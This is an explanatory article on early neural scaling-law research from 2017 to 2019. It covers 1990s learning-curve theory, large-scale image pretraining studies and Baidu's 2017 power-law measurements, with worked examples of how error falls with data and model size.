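# Precursors of neural scaling laws, 2017 to 2019

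## Background: learning curves, power laws and training compute

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's error from its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known ones come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues), which OpenAI released in January 2020. Theorists had already derived formulas of the same mathematical form for very small networks around 1990, and researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories used one in 1993 to decide whether a long training run was worthwhile. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups found the same regularities, or results that fit them, in far larger systems.

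### How a network learns, and how to measure it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It might take the pixels of an image and output a label, or take the opening words of a sentence and output a probability for each possible next word. The parameters start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. To train the network, a program runs a batch of examples through it and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs were from the correct answers. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next batch. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

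For language models, the loss is nearly always cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next word. Using the natural logarithm, the loss on a word is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 if it gave it one tenth, and zero if it gave it a probability of one.

A network with enough parameters can memorize its training examples, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers are therefore interested in generalization error, the error on examples not used in training. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992) defined it in *Four Types of Learning Curves* as the average probability of a wrong decision on a new example after training on a given number of examples. In practice, researchers estimate it by measuring the error on a test set held back from training.

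Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that one training run takes. Kaplan and colleagues use a simple estimate for it. When a token (a word or piece of a word) passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out the adjustments afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

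compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, or about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, the unit OpenAI prefers. A developer with a fixed compute budget must train a larger model on fewer tokens.

### The learning-curve formula

A learning curve plots generalization error against the number of training examples. Engineers also watch a training curve during each run, which plots error against the number of training steps on one dataset, and Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, warn against confusing the two. Each point on a learning curve comes from a separate training run on a different amount of data, which makes these curves expensive to produce. The usual formula is

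error(m) = α·m^β + γ

where m is the number of training examples. The coefficient α sets the overall scale of the error. The exponent β is negative, and its magnitude determines how quickly extra data helps. The constant γ is a floor that no amount of data removes.

An error floor can have two causes. A small network can run out of capacity, and Hestness and colleagues use γ in this sense when they fit curves for networks of fixed size. The task itself can also set a floor, because some handwritten digits are illegible and nobody can predict the next word of a sentence with certainty. This second kind of error is called irreducible, and a larger network does not reduce it. The formula also breaks down when there is almost no data, because the network then does no better than guessing, which means an error of 90% in a task with ten equally common classes. The power law describes the range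 between the guessing level and the floor. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) includes both the guessing level and the irreducible error in its own formula.

When γ is small enough to ignore, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log error = log α + β·log m

This is the equation of a straight line with slope β. A power law is therefore straight on axes where each step multiplies the quantity by ten, and every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^β. When γ is not negligible, the line bends and levels off as the error approaches the floor.

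Suppose β = −0.5, there is no floor, and a classifier has a 10% error rate after 100 examples. Halving the error takes four times the data, because 4^−0.5 = 1/2, so the error is 5% at 400 examples and 2.5% at 1,600. Now suppose the error at 100 examples is still 10%, but the floor is 5%. The error is then 7.5% at 400 examples and 6.25% at 1,600, and it never reaches 5%.

Small differences in the exponent have large consequences for cost. With no floor:

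| Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 90% |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 68% |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 37% |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 21% |
| −0.05 | about 1 million times | 11% |

Not every learner follows a power law. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, covers evidence for exponential curves as well as power laws, and highlights cases where performance gets worse with more data.

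### Theory in the early 1990s

Theorists wanted to derive the exponent from first principles. Amari and colleagues used an approximation from statistical physics and found four cases. If the training labels contain no mistakes and exactly one setting of the parameters is correct, the error falls as 1/m (β = −1). If the labels contain no mistakes but a region of settings is correct, it falls as 1/m². With noisy labels, the error of a deterministic network falls only as 1/√m (β = −0.5), while the error of a network with random outputs approaches a constant floor at the rate 1/m.

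Amari's *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) proved that, for noiseless yes-or-no tasks and any architecture, the average uncertainty about the next answer approaches d/m, where d is the number of parameters and m is the number of training examples. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) treated the trained network as a physical system with a temperature. It concluded that learning curves follow an inverse power law when a network has continuously varying weights and smooth internal functions. Some networks without that smoothness instead jump abruptly from poor to perfect generalization.

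The tests of this theory were tiny by later standards. In the mid-1990s Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, used a parallel supercomputer to train networks of up to 256 parameters on up to 32,768 examples. They already called the formulas "scaling laws". With enough data they found the predicted pattern, an excess error equal to the number of parameters divided by 2m, where m is the number of examples. One network with 108 parameters followed this pattern above roughly 3,000 examples. Below that, its error fell faster than 1/m, and the curve had a kink near 400 examples, where the network's units stopped duplicating one another and began to specialise.

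In these simulations, a randomly generated "teacher" network of the same shape as the learner produced the examples, so the learner could always represent a perfect solution, an advantage that real applications lack. Müller and colleagues expected practical problems to show improvement faster than 1/m. Later measurements on speech, text and images showed slower improvement, with exponents well below 0.5 in magnitude.

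The theory also gave little reason to build big networks. Both formulas have the number of parameters in the numerator, so a larger network has a larger error for the same amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues later found the reverse in language models: larger networks reached a given loss with fewer examples. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because in the simulations the teacher grew along with the learner, which made the task harder, whereas the text a language model must predict stays the same.

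Other theorists looked for guaranteed upper bounds on the error instead of its average. Hestness and colleagues reviewed this work in 2017 and judged the bounds usually too loose for real applications.

### Experiments before 2017

In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Laboratories had a practical motive. They wanted to choose between classifiers without training all of them on a full database. The classifier that does best on a small sample may not do best on the full database, because learning curves can cross. Extrapolating the curves is also difficult, because the floor bends the line to be extended. They therefore measured the error on the training examples as well as the test error. As the data grows, training error rises towards the floor from below, while test error falls towards it from above at about the same rate. Their sum is then roughly constant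 at twice the floor. Subtracting training error from test error cancels the floor and leaves a pure power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

They applied this to a modified version of LeNet, a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on the full set of 60,000 images would take three weeks. From three measurements at up to 12,000 images, they predicted that the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one when trained on the full set. They therefore did the full run, and the result agreed well with the prediction. Their exponents lay between −0.5 and −1, as the theory required. They also found that harder tasks had both a higher floor and a smaller exponent, which no existing theory explained.

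Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, complained that language researchers still compared algorithms on a million words or less, when hundreds of billions were available online. Their test problem was choosing between easily confused words such as "to", "too" and "two". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so training data is free. Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, gives the details. Accuracy seemed to be levelling off at the customary million words, but it kept rising when they trained five learning methods on up to a billion words (one could be trained on only 100 million). The worst method with about 20 million words beat the best with one million. A trivial method that mostly counted neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so the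 learning curves crossed, as Cortes and colleagues had warned could happen.

Banko and Brill described their curves as log-linear, meaning that accuracy rises by a constant number of points for each tenfold increase in data. That trend must eventually stop because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Hestness and colleagues later read the same results as an apparent power law in the error, which is hard to distinguish from a log-linear trend over a limited range. Banko and Brill's study also gives a rough idea of where the error would stop falling. In a sample of the mistakes that one method still made after training on a billion words, 57% involved contexts too rare in the training text, which more data might fix. Another 42% needed information that the method did not use.

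Eight years later, three researchers at Google made a general argument for data. Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, summarised an article he wrote with Alon Halevy and Peter Norvig, which urged researchers to stop seeking elegant theories and use data instead. Anderson (2015), in *Creating a Data-Driven Organization*, quotes its best-known claim, that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models". The article only partly anticipated the 2020 result. Kaplan and colleagues agreed that clever design matters less than scale, but suggested that "big models may be more important than big data".

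The nearest precedent in deep learning was a speech recognition experiment in *Deep Speech 2* (2015), from the Chinese internet company Baidu. The developers trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples of their English recordings, ranging from 120 to 12,000 hours. Its word error rate fell from 29.2% to 8.5% on ordinary recordings and from 51.0% to 13.6% on noisy ones. The developers called this a power law, with errors falling about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. On ordinary recordings, however, the first tenfold increase cut errors by 53% and the second by 39%, a slight departure from a power law, perhaps because the size of the network was fixed. A 40% cut corresponds to an exponent of about −0.22, whereas the theoretical value of −0.5 would have given a 68% cut. This gap between theory and practice was thus in print two years before Baidu's researchers measured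 it systematically. One of the system's developers, Dario Amodei, was later an author of the 2020 paper.

### What the January 2020 paper added

Nearly all of this earlier work varied only the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues varied data, model size and training compute for Transformer language models, and found a power law in each when the other two were not limiting performance. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The exponents were −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. These formulas have no γ because Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the lines, though they knew that one must come, since text is never fully predictable. The proportions of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered. They also derived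 from the formulas that ten times the compute is best spent on making the model about five times larger and processing about twice as much data, a rule that Hoffmann and colleagues revised in 2022. The paper offered no solid theory of why the laws hold, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law in cross-entropy as unclear. Kaplan and colleagues named Banko and Brill among their early predecessors and Hestness and colleagues among the closest.

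## Large image datasets in computer vision, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 most vision researchers still trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that processors had become more powerful and networks larger every year since 2012, while the largest training set had stayed the same size. They wanted to know what 10 or 100 times as much data would do. Labelling that many images by hand was impractical, so they and later researchers used labels that were easier to obtain but often wrong.

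In most of these experiments, researchers first pretrained a network to predict the labels of the large dataset, then adapted it to a smaller target task. They either fine-tuned it, training all its parameters a little further on the target data, or froze it and trained only a final classification layer. The resulting curves therefore plot performance on one task against the amount of data for another, unlike the learning curves of the 1990s. The usual target was ImageNet. Below, "accuracy" means the share of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for which the network's top prediction is correct.

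### Google's 300 million images

Sun and colleagues used JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of 300 million web images with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels using web signals, links between pages and user feedback. About 20% of the labels were wrong (the algorithm confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses, for example), and the researchers could not estimate how many correct labels were missing.

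They trained ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer network, on JFT-300M for two months using 50 graphics processors. After fine-tuning, it reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. Object detection, which requires locating objects as well as naming them, improved more. Average precision on the COCO benchmark rose from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100, and to 37.4 when the network trained on ImageNet before JFT-300M.

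To measure the effect of dataset size, they also pretrained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. They concluded that performance grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, the pattern that Banko and Brill had called log-linear. Four dataset sizes, from 10 to 300 million images, are weak evidence for any particular formula. Every run made four passes through its data, so the network with the most data also received 30 times as much training as the one with the least. The curve therefore combines the effects of more data and more compute.

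The results of the full run probably understate the benefit of the data. A complete training schedule would have taken about ten passes through the data, and the detection score was still rising when the researchers ran out of time, from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.1 after 2.6 and 36.8 after four. They also based their settings on experience with a million images, not 300 million.

"Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era" (2017) also compared 30 million images covering only ImageNet's classes with 30 million covering all 18,291 categories. The detection scores were close, at 31.2 and 31.9 respectively, which suggests that the benefit came mostly from the number of images.

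### 3.5 billion Instagram images

Ten months later, a team at Facebook used about ten times as many images as the earlier dataset contained. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) collected up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images and used the hashtags as labels. They chose hashtags that matched nouns in the dictionary database WordNet and merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, but did not clean the data manually. They trained ResNeXt networks with between 43 million and 829 million parameters. Training one with 193 million parameters on all 3.5 billion images took about 22 days on 336 graphics processors.

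The largest network reached 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on 940 million images. The same family of networks levelled off at about 79.6% when trained on ImageNet alone. That is slightly above the 79.2% that Sun and colleagues got with JFT-300M, so a year of better network design and training had raised accuracy about as much as their extra 300 million images.

Mahajan and colleagues also trained on subsets ranging from 3.5 million to 3.5 billion images and again found that accuracy grew nearly logarithmically with the number of images. Growth slowed on easier tasks, where accuracy was approaching its ceiling. Between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images, it slowed even on harder tasks where no ceiling was apparent.

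The choice of labels mattered as much as the quantity of data. With frozen networks, training on 940 million images with 1,500 hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's classes gave 83.3% accuracy on ImageNet, while 3.5 billion images with 17,000 hashtags gave 83.6%. On a harder version of ImageNet with 9,000 classes, the larger set of hashtags was better by about 7 points. Showing the network rare hashtags more often than they occur on Instagram added 5 to 6 points.

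Wrong labels reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Replacing 10% of the hashtags with random ones lowered it by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. However, pretraining on hashtags gave worse results than ordinary ImageNet pretraining on a task that requires locating points on the human body, with a score of 65.3 compared with 67.0. This may be because a hashtag names what is in a picture without giving its position.

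### EfficientNet and the shape of a network

These studies enlarged networks in whatever way was convenient. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, asked how best to use extra computation to enlarge a network when the training data stays the same. Researchers can enlarge an image network by adding layers (depth), adding channels to each layer (width), or using larger input images (resolution). Doubling the depth doubles the number of operations, while doubling the width or the resolution quadruples it.

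Tan and Le tied all three to a single number φ:

depth = 1.2^φ, width = 1.1^φ, resolution = 1.15^φ

They found the three constants with a small search on a small network, requiring that raising φ by one roughly double the operations. They then used the same constants for all larger networks, where a new search would have taken far too much computation. At φ = 3 the network is about 1.7 times as deep and 1.3 times as wide as the small one, takes images about 1.5 times as large on each side, and needs about seven times the operations.

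"EfficientNet" tested its scaling rule by enlarging one small network in four ways, so that each version needed about 1.8 billion operations per image. Increasing depth, width or resolution alone raised accuracy from 77.3% to about 79%, while increasing all three together raised it to 81.1%. The largest network in the family, EfficientNet-B7, reached 84.3% with 66 million parameters, matching an earlier Google network with 557 million.

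The results are therefore evidence that both scale and design matter. Kaplan and colleagues later found that a language model's proportions hardly matter, but in these image networks good proportions added about two points of accuracy, and a better starting design cut most of the parameters. EfficientNet's gains also shrank as the models grew and the dataset stayed the same. Going from B0, the smallest model, to B3 took 4.6 times the computation and removed about 20% of the errors, while going from B5 to B7 took 3.7 times the computation and removed about 4%. Later that year, Rosenfeld and colleagues noted that Tan and Le had not provided a way to predict such gains.

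### Noisy Student and Big Transfer

In November 2019, *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, by Xie, Luong and colleagues at Google, showed that a large dataset could help without labels of its own. The team trained an EfficientNet "teacher" on ImageNet, then used it to label the JFT images, ignoring their original labels. They kept the images labelled with reasonably high confidence, balanced the classes, and ended up with 130 million images, 81 million of them distinct.

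Next they trained a "student" network, at least as large as the teacher, on ImageNet and the newly labelled images together. The teacher had labelled clean images, but they trained the student to predict those labels from distorted ones while randomly switching off parts of its network. This noise is meant to stop the student from merely copying the teacher. The student then became the teacher for the next round.

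After three rounds, a network with 480 million parameters reached 88.4%, according to the revised version of the paper. The same network reached 85.5% without the unlabelled images, and B7, a seventh of its size, reached 85.0%. In this comparison, the unlabelled images added 2.9 points and the larger network added 0.5. Accuracy improved much more on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because ordinary networks misclassify them, rising from 49.6% to 83.7%.

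A month later another Google team, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), returned to ordinary labels in *Big Transfer (BiT)*. They pretrained networks of several sizes on three datasets: standard ImageNet, the full ImageNet with 14.2 million images, and JFT-300M. Their largest network had 928 million parameters and reached 87.5% accuracy on ImageNet in the revised paper. When fine-tuned on only ten labelled examples of each ImageNet class, it reached 76.8%, close to what Sun and colleagues' network had achieved in 2017 with the full training set.

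### Why more data needed a larger model

All of these groups varied network size as well as the data, and they agree that extra data does little for a small network. In Sun and colleagues' detection tests, switching from ImageNet to JFT-300M added 1.87 points for a 50-layer network and about 3 for a 152-layer one. In Facebook's detection tests, the smallest network gained little from the Instagram images and sometimes got worse. In a Noisy Student experiment, a network with 19 million parameters scored 83.9% with about 8 million unlabelled images and 84.0% with 130 million. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey of work on the JFT and Instagram datasets, found that model capacity was a bottleneck in every paper it covered.

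The clearest numbers come from Kolesnikov and colleagues' results on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings:

| Network | Pretrained on 1.28 million images | 14.2 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30.8% | 35.0% | 37.6% |
| Largest | 36.0% | 47.0% | 58.7% |

Moving from the first dataset to the third added 7 points for the smallest network and 23 for the largest. Enlarging the network added 5 points with the smallest dataset and 21 with the largest. The three datasets differ in content as well as size, so the table does not isolate the effect of dataset size. Still, an experiment that varied only the network or only the dataset would have badly underestimated the benefit of scale. On some other tests, the smallest network did worse with JFT-300M than with 14 million images.

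This is probably because the small network reaches the capacity floor described earlier, while a large network trained on a small dataset has little left to learn from it. Rosenfeld and colleagues' 2019 formula has separate terms for the error due to limited network size and the error due to limited data.

A 2015 study of 100 million Flickr photographs may have misled researchers by finding that detection performance stopped improving as the number of images grew. Sun and colleagues suspected that the networks used, AlexNet and VGG, were too limited to benefit from more images, though they also thought the Flickr labels were noisier and the images less varied.

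Too little training can also hide the benefit of a larger dataset. When Kolesnikov and colleagues trained on the 14-million-image dataset with the usual ImageNet training budget, the results were worse than with ImageNet. With three to ten times that budget, the results were clearly better. On JFT-300M, one network seemed to have stopped improving after eight GPU-weeks (equivalent to one GPU running for eight weeks), but after eight GPU-months it had obviously improved. A researcher with an ordinary budget could reasonably have concluded that large datasets were not worth using.

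### Logarithm or power law?

Sun and colleagues described performance as growing logarithmically with dataset size. Five months later, Baidu's researchers described error on ImageNet as following a power law. As with Banko and Brill's results, the two descriptions are hard to tell apart over a limited range of dataset sizes.

Suppose the error is 30% after 10 million images and falls with an exponent of −0.1. The middle column below gives the resulting accuracy. The right-hand column gives values from a logarithmic formula that matches it at 10 million and 300 million images.

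| Images | Power law in the error | Logarithmic growth in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 30 million | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| 100 million | 76.2% | 75.9% |
| 300 million | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| 3 billion | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| 3 trillion | 91.5% | 102.1% |

The two formulas never differ by more than about a third of a point across the range that Sun and colleagues tested. This is because n^β equals e^(β·ln n), which is close to 1 + β·ln n when β·ln n is small. With a small exponent, the data must grow by a very large factor before the difference is visible.

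Facebook's data covered a 1,000-fold range, enough for the two formulas in this example to differ by more than a point in the middle of that range. Random variation was also small, since pretraining on two different samples of a billion images changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. On a logarithmic plot, a power law would produce the slowdown seen above a billion images, but so would a network with too little capacity.

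Later papers compared the formulas directly. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) fitted a power law, a logarithm and two other curves to ImageNet accuracy. Using results on up to 600,000 images, all four predicted accuracy at 900,000 images with errors of 1 to 6 points. The logarithm did slightly better than the power law, and an arctangent curve beat both. These small errors in accuracy led to large errors in data requirements, with estimates of the number of images needed for 67% accuracy off by 120,000 to 310,000. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023), a piecewise power law extrapolated best on average, followed by the ordinary power law. A good fit in this range is therefore weak evidence about which formula is correct, and even weaker evidence about accuracy at 100 times the data.

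### What outsiders could not check

Google did not release JFT-300M. The Instagram images were publicly visible, but Mahajan and colleagues acknowledged that other groups could not identify the exact images used or download them in bulk, so nobody could replicate the results. Outsiders could not check the learning curves, the estimate that 20% of labels were wrong, or the claims about overlap with the test images.

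Overlap matters because a network might remember a test image that it saw during pretraining. Sun and colleagues reported in an appendix that 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 11%, had near-duplicates in JFT-300M. Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook gave the figure as 1.78%. They probably copied the wrong number, since Sun and colleagues reported 1.78% as the share of validation images with near-duplicates in ImageNet's own training set. Nobody outside Google could check by counting the duplicates, because they didn't have the dataset.

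The duplicates seem to have done little harm. Sun and colleagues' ImageNet result was 79.2% with the duplicates and 79.3% without, and Kolesnikov and colleagues also found hardly any difference. But the companies ran these checks themselves.

Public datasets allowed a partial test of the main claim, that more data helps. Kolesnikov and colleagues' largest network reached 81.3% accuracy after pretraining on standard ImageNet and 85.4% after pretraining on the full version, which was also publicly available. Xie and colleagues repeated part of their work with YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr images, and EfficientNet-B7 reached 86.2%, compared with 86.4% using JFT. By the end of 2019, an outside group with enough computing power could have confirmed the claim, but only up to about 100 million images.

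### Vision pretraining after 2019

Google continued with larger versions of the same experiment. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained models of five million to two billion parameters on up to three billion images, using the Transformer design from language models. The largest reached 90.45% on ImageNet. They described the results with a power law in training compute C, adjusted at both ends:

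error = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

Here c is the error floor, and d accounts for chance-level performance at very low compute. The smallest model performed the same regardless of dataset size, while the largest still improved when the dataset grew from one billion to three billion images.

The floor c is partly due to the test's labels. When Kolesnikov and colleagues had people review their network's remaining ImageNet mistakes, the reviewers clearly agreed with the official label in only 19% of cases, so ImageNet accuracy had become a poor measure of further progress.

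Researchers were still pretraining models on billions of images in 2025, increasingly without labels. Meta's DINOv3, released that August, has about seven billion parameters and was trained on roughly 1.7 billion unlabelled images.

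## Baidu's power-law measurements, December 2017

Banko and Brill, the Deep Speech 2 developers, and Sun and colleagues had each measured how error falls with data in a single field. In December 2017, Hestness and eight colleagues at Baidu published learning curves for four fields: machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They wanted a way to estimate in advance how much data and computation an improvement in accuracy would require. Better network designs could also improve accuracy, but the researchers thought such advances often depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas developers have more control over the size of their datasets and computers.

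### How the researchers measured the curves

For each task, the Baidu researchers took a model design that had recently set a record and reproduced its result. They shuffled the training data so that a small sample would resemble the whole, then divided it into shards, each about twice as large as the last, starting with 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%. The largest shard was typically 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They scored every network on the same held-out examples.

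They then trained versions of the design with fewer or narrower layers on the smallest shard and kept the one with the lowest error. For each larger shard, they tried a range of somewhat larger networks and again kept the best. In most cases they also searched over the batch size (the number of examples processed at each step) and the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). Finally, they fitted a power law to the best results. The study used about 50 years of GPU time, and the longest runs took six weeks.

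In the translation tests, the error of networks fixed at 17 million and 48 million parameters fell as a power law, with exponents of −0.360 and −0.300, then levelled off when the networks ran out of capacity. The curve through the best network for each shard followed a power law for longer but was flatter, with an exponent of about −0.128. The researchers used this kind of curve for their main results because developers usually enlarge their networks as their data grows.

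### Error against data, and model size against data

The study produced two formulas for each task:

lowest error = α·m^β

parameters of the best network = σ·m^p

The first is the usual learning-curve formula without its floor, with m counted in words, characters, images or whatever the task uses. In the second, the exponent p is positive because the best network gets larger as the data grows. The last two columns of this table follow from β, assuming no floor:

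| Task | Measure of error | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times | 26% |
| Predicting words | Cross-entropy loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times | 14% |
| Predicting characters | Cross-entropy loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times | 19% |
| Image classification | Wrong top prediction | −0.309 | 9 times | 51% |
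| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times | 50% |

All five exponents are smaller in magnitude than the −0.5 or −1 of the theory from the early 1990s.

Halving the loss of a word model may not be possible with any amount of data. The best word models of the time had a loss of 3.37, and half of that is 1.69. This is well below 2.48, the target that Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos chose in a 2019 follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, because it was near an estimate of how unpredictable English is.

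Comparing exponents between tasks is also risky, because they depend on the error measure. The same image networks had an exponent of −0.309 when only the top prediction counted, −0.488 when any of the top five counted, and −0.350 for cross-entropy loss. Small uncertainties also matter a lot when the exponent is close to zero. In their main text, Hestness and colleagues gave −0.0656, to within 1%, for two kinds of word model, but their appendix lists one of them at −0.070. Halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data at the first value and 20,000 times as much at the second.

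The second formula gives the network size needed for a dataset of a given size. For most of the word models, p was about 0.69, so ten times the data requires about five times the parameters. For images it was 0.57 (nearly four times the parameters), and for characters it was 0.78 or 0.92, depending on the training method. The researchers expected p to stay below 1, because a network that grew as fast as its dataset would be no better than storing the data.

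If compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, and the number of passes through the data stays the same, a word model with ten times the data needs about 49 times the compute, since 10^0.69 × 10 ≈ 49. Its loss falls by 14%.

The researchers did not fit a general law relating error to model size or to compute. Combining their two formulas gives a law for model size, in which a word model's loss scales as the number of parameters to the power −0.066/0.69, or about −0.096. But this holds only if the data grows along with the network. The exponent of −0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 applies when the network grows and data is not a constraint.

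The second formula gives the best network for a fixed dataset, not the best way to spend a compute budget. The Baidu researchers trained their networks until the networks stopped improving. Under the rule for compute budgets that Kaplan and colleagues derived, developers should stop training long before that point.

### The three regions of a learning curve

The paper sketches a learning curve and labels the stages described earlier: a small-data region, where a network can only guess; a power-law region; and an irreducible-error region, where the curve flattens.

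The image tests showed the first two regions. With fewer than about 25 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the networks got about 99.9% of their answers wrong, the same as random guessing. With more images, the error began to follow the power law. Hestness and colleagues confirmed the third region only on toy problems and never reached it on a real task. Their measurements therefore did not show how far the straight lines would continue.

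Small speech networks levelled off too, but because they lacked capacity. One with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A network with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend up to a much larger amount of data.

### Better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper

The finding that most surprised later readers was that a model's design had little effect on the slope of its power law. Two kinds of word model had nearly the same slope: LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, and recurrent highway networks, which organise that memory differently. Increasing the LSTM's depth from two layers to four made it about 1.5% less accurate but barely changed the slope. Two speech recognition systems with very different structures had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

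Changing the optimizer, the rule for updating a model's parameters during training, had a similar effect. Character models trained with the optimizer Adam had about 5% lower loss than those trained with stochastic gradient descent at every dataset size, and the exponents were almost the same (−0.095 and −0.094).

Model design still matters, because when the exponent is small, a modest reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in data. At an exponent of −0.094, lowering the loss by 5% has the same effect as using 1.7 times as much data. For a word model at −0.066, a design that lowers the loss by 14% matches the effect of ten times the data, or about 49 times the compute by the estimate above. If the slopes really are the same, the better design keeps that advantage at every scale.

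The evidence for equal slopes was also narrow. Hestness and colleagues compared only two designs each for word prediction and speech, all of them recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. For images they tested only ResNets of different depths and widths, and for translation only one type of network. They did not test the Transformer, which Google researchers had introduced six months earlier and which soon replaced recurrent networks in language modelling. They said that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent", which is weaker than saying that none exist.

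### Limits of the measurements

The datasets were modest even for 2017. The largest shard for word models was 40% of the public Billion Word Dataset, or about 300 million words, and the networks predicted only the 10,000 most common words. The character models used at most 4% of the same dataset. The image tests used up to 62% of ImageNet, though Sun and colleagues had already trained on 300 million images. Only the speech data, about 12,000 hours of recordings, was close to industrial scale.

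Results also drifted above the trend on the largest shards, starting at 10% of the dataset for word models and 2% for character models. The researchers attributed this to training difficulties, and larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap. Some of the largest networks also did not fit in GPU memory. These explanations are plausible, but they make the power law hard to refute. If researchers keep tuning only when a result is above the line, their final points will tend to lie on it.

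A logarithmic formula is as hard to rule out for the word models as it was for Sun and colleagues' image results. Across the 400-fold range of the word-model data, a logarithmic formula with the same endpoints stays within about 2% of the power law. The case for a power law is stronger for Baidu's image and speech results, where the error fell much further.

The study measured only error rates and losses, and its formulas do not predict whether a model can answer a question or summarise an article.

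### Debugging, data budgets and hardware

The researchers proposed several practical uses for their curves. Engineers could use them for debugging, since a result well above the line suggests a problem with the data, the network or the training settings. The researchers had noticed the problems with their own largest language models this way. Managers could estimate how much data they needed to reach an accuracy target and decide whether collecting it was worthwhile.

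The power laws also suggested a way to compare designs with less computation. If all designs improve at the same rate as data grows, the best design on a small dataset should also be the best on a large one, so researchers can compare designs on small datasets and scale up only the best one. If the rates differ, the curves can cross, as Banko and Brill's did. Hestness and colleagues pointed out a different danger, that a badly initialised network may do no better than guessing even when it has enough data to learn.

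The curves let hardware designers predict the accuracy gains from faster chips. The researchers suggested that techniques such as low-precision arithmetic, which sacrifice up to 20% of accuracy for speed, might easily make up for the loss by allowing larger training runs. Their exponents support this more for some tasks than for others. If the loss is a 20% increase in error, an image classifier can make it up with 1.8 times the data, but a word-level language model needs about 16 times as much.

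### The 2019 follow-up

Three of the nine researchers used the formulas to make projections. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos asked experts for accuracy targets that would be desirable in products, and consulted published estimates of irreducible error. They then calculated the data and network size needed to reach each target, and how long one pass through that data would take on a single chip similar to Nvidia's V100, a leading GPU of the time:

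| Task | Error: best at the time → target | Increase in data | Increase in parameters | Projected parameters | One pass on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 3.37 → 2.48 nats per word | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion | about 84 years |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 → 0.70 bits per character | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion | about 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% → 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion | about 44 years |
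| Speech recognition | 9.5% → 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 727 million | 93 days |
| Image classification | 19.4% → 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 732 million | 84 days |

The speech figure may contain a mistake, since the published exponent and targets imply about 20 times the data.

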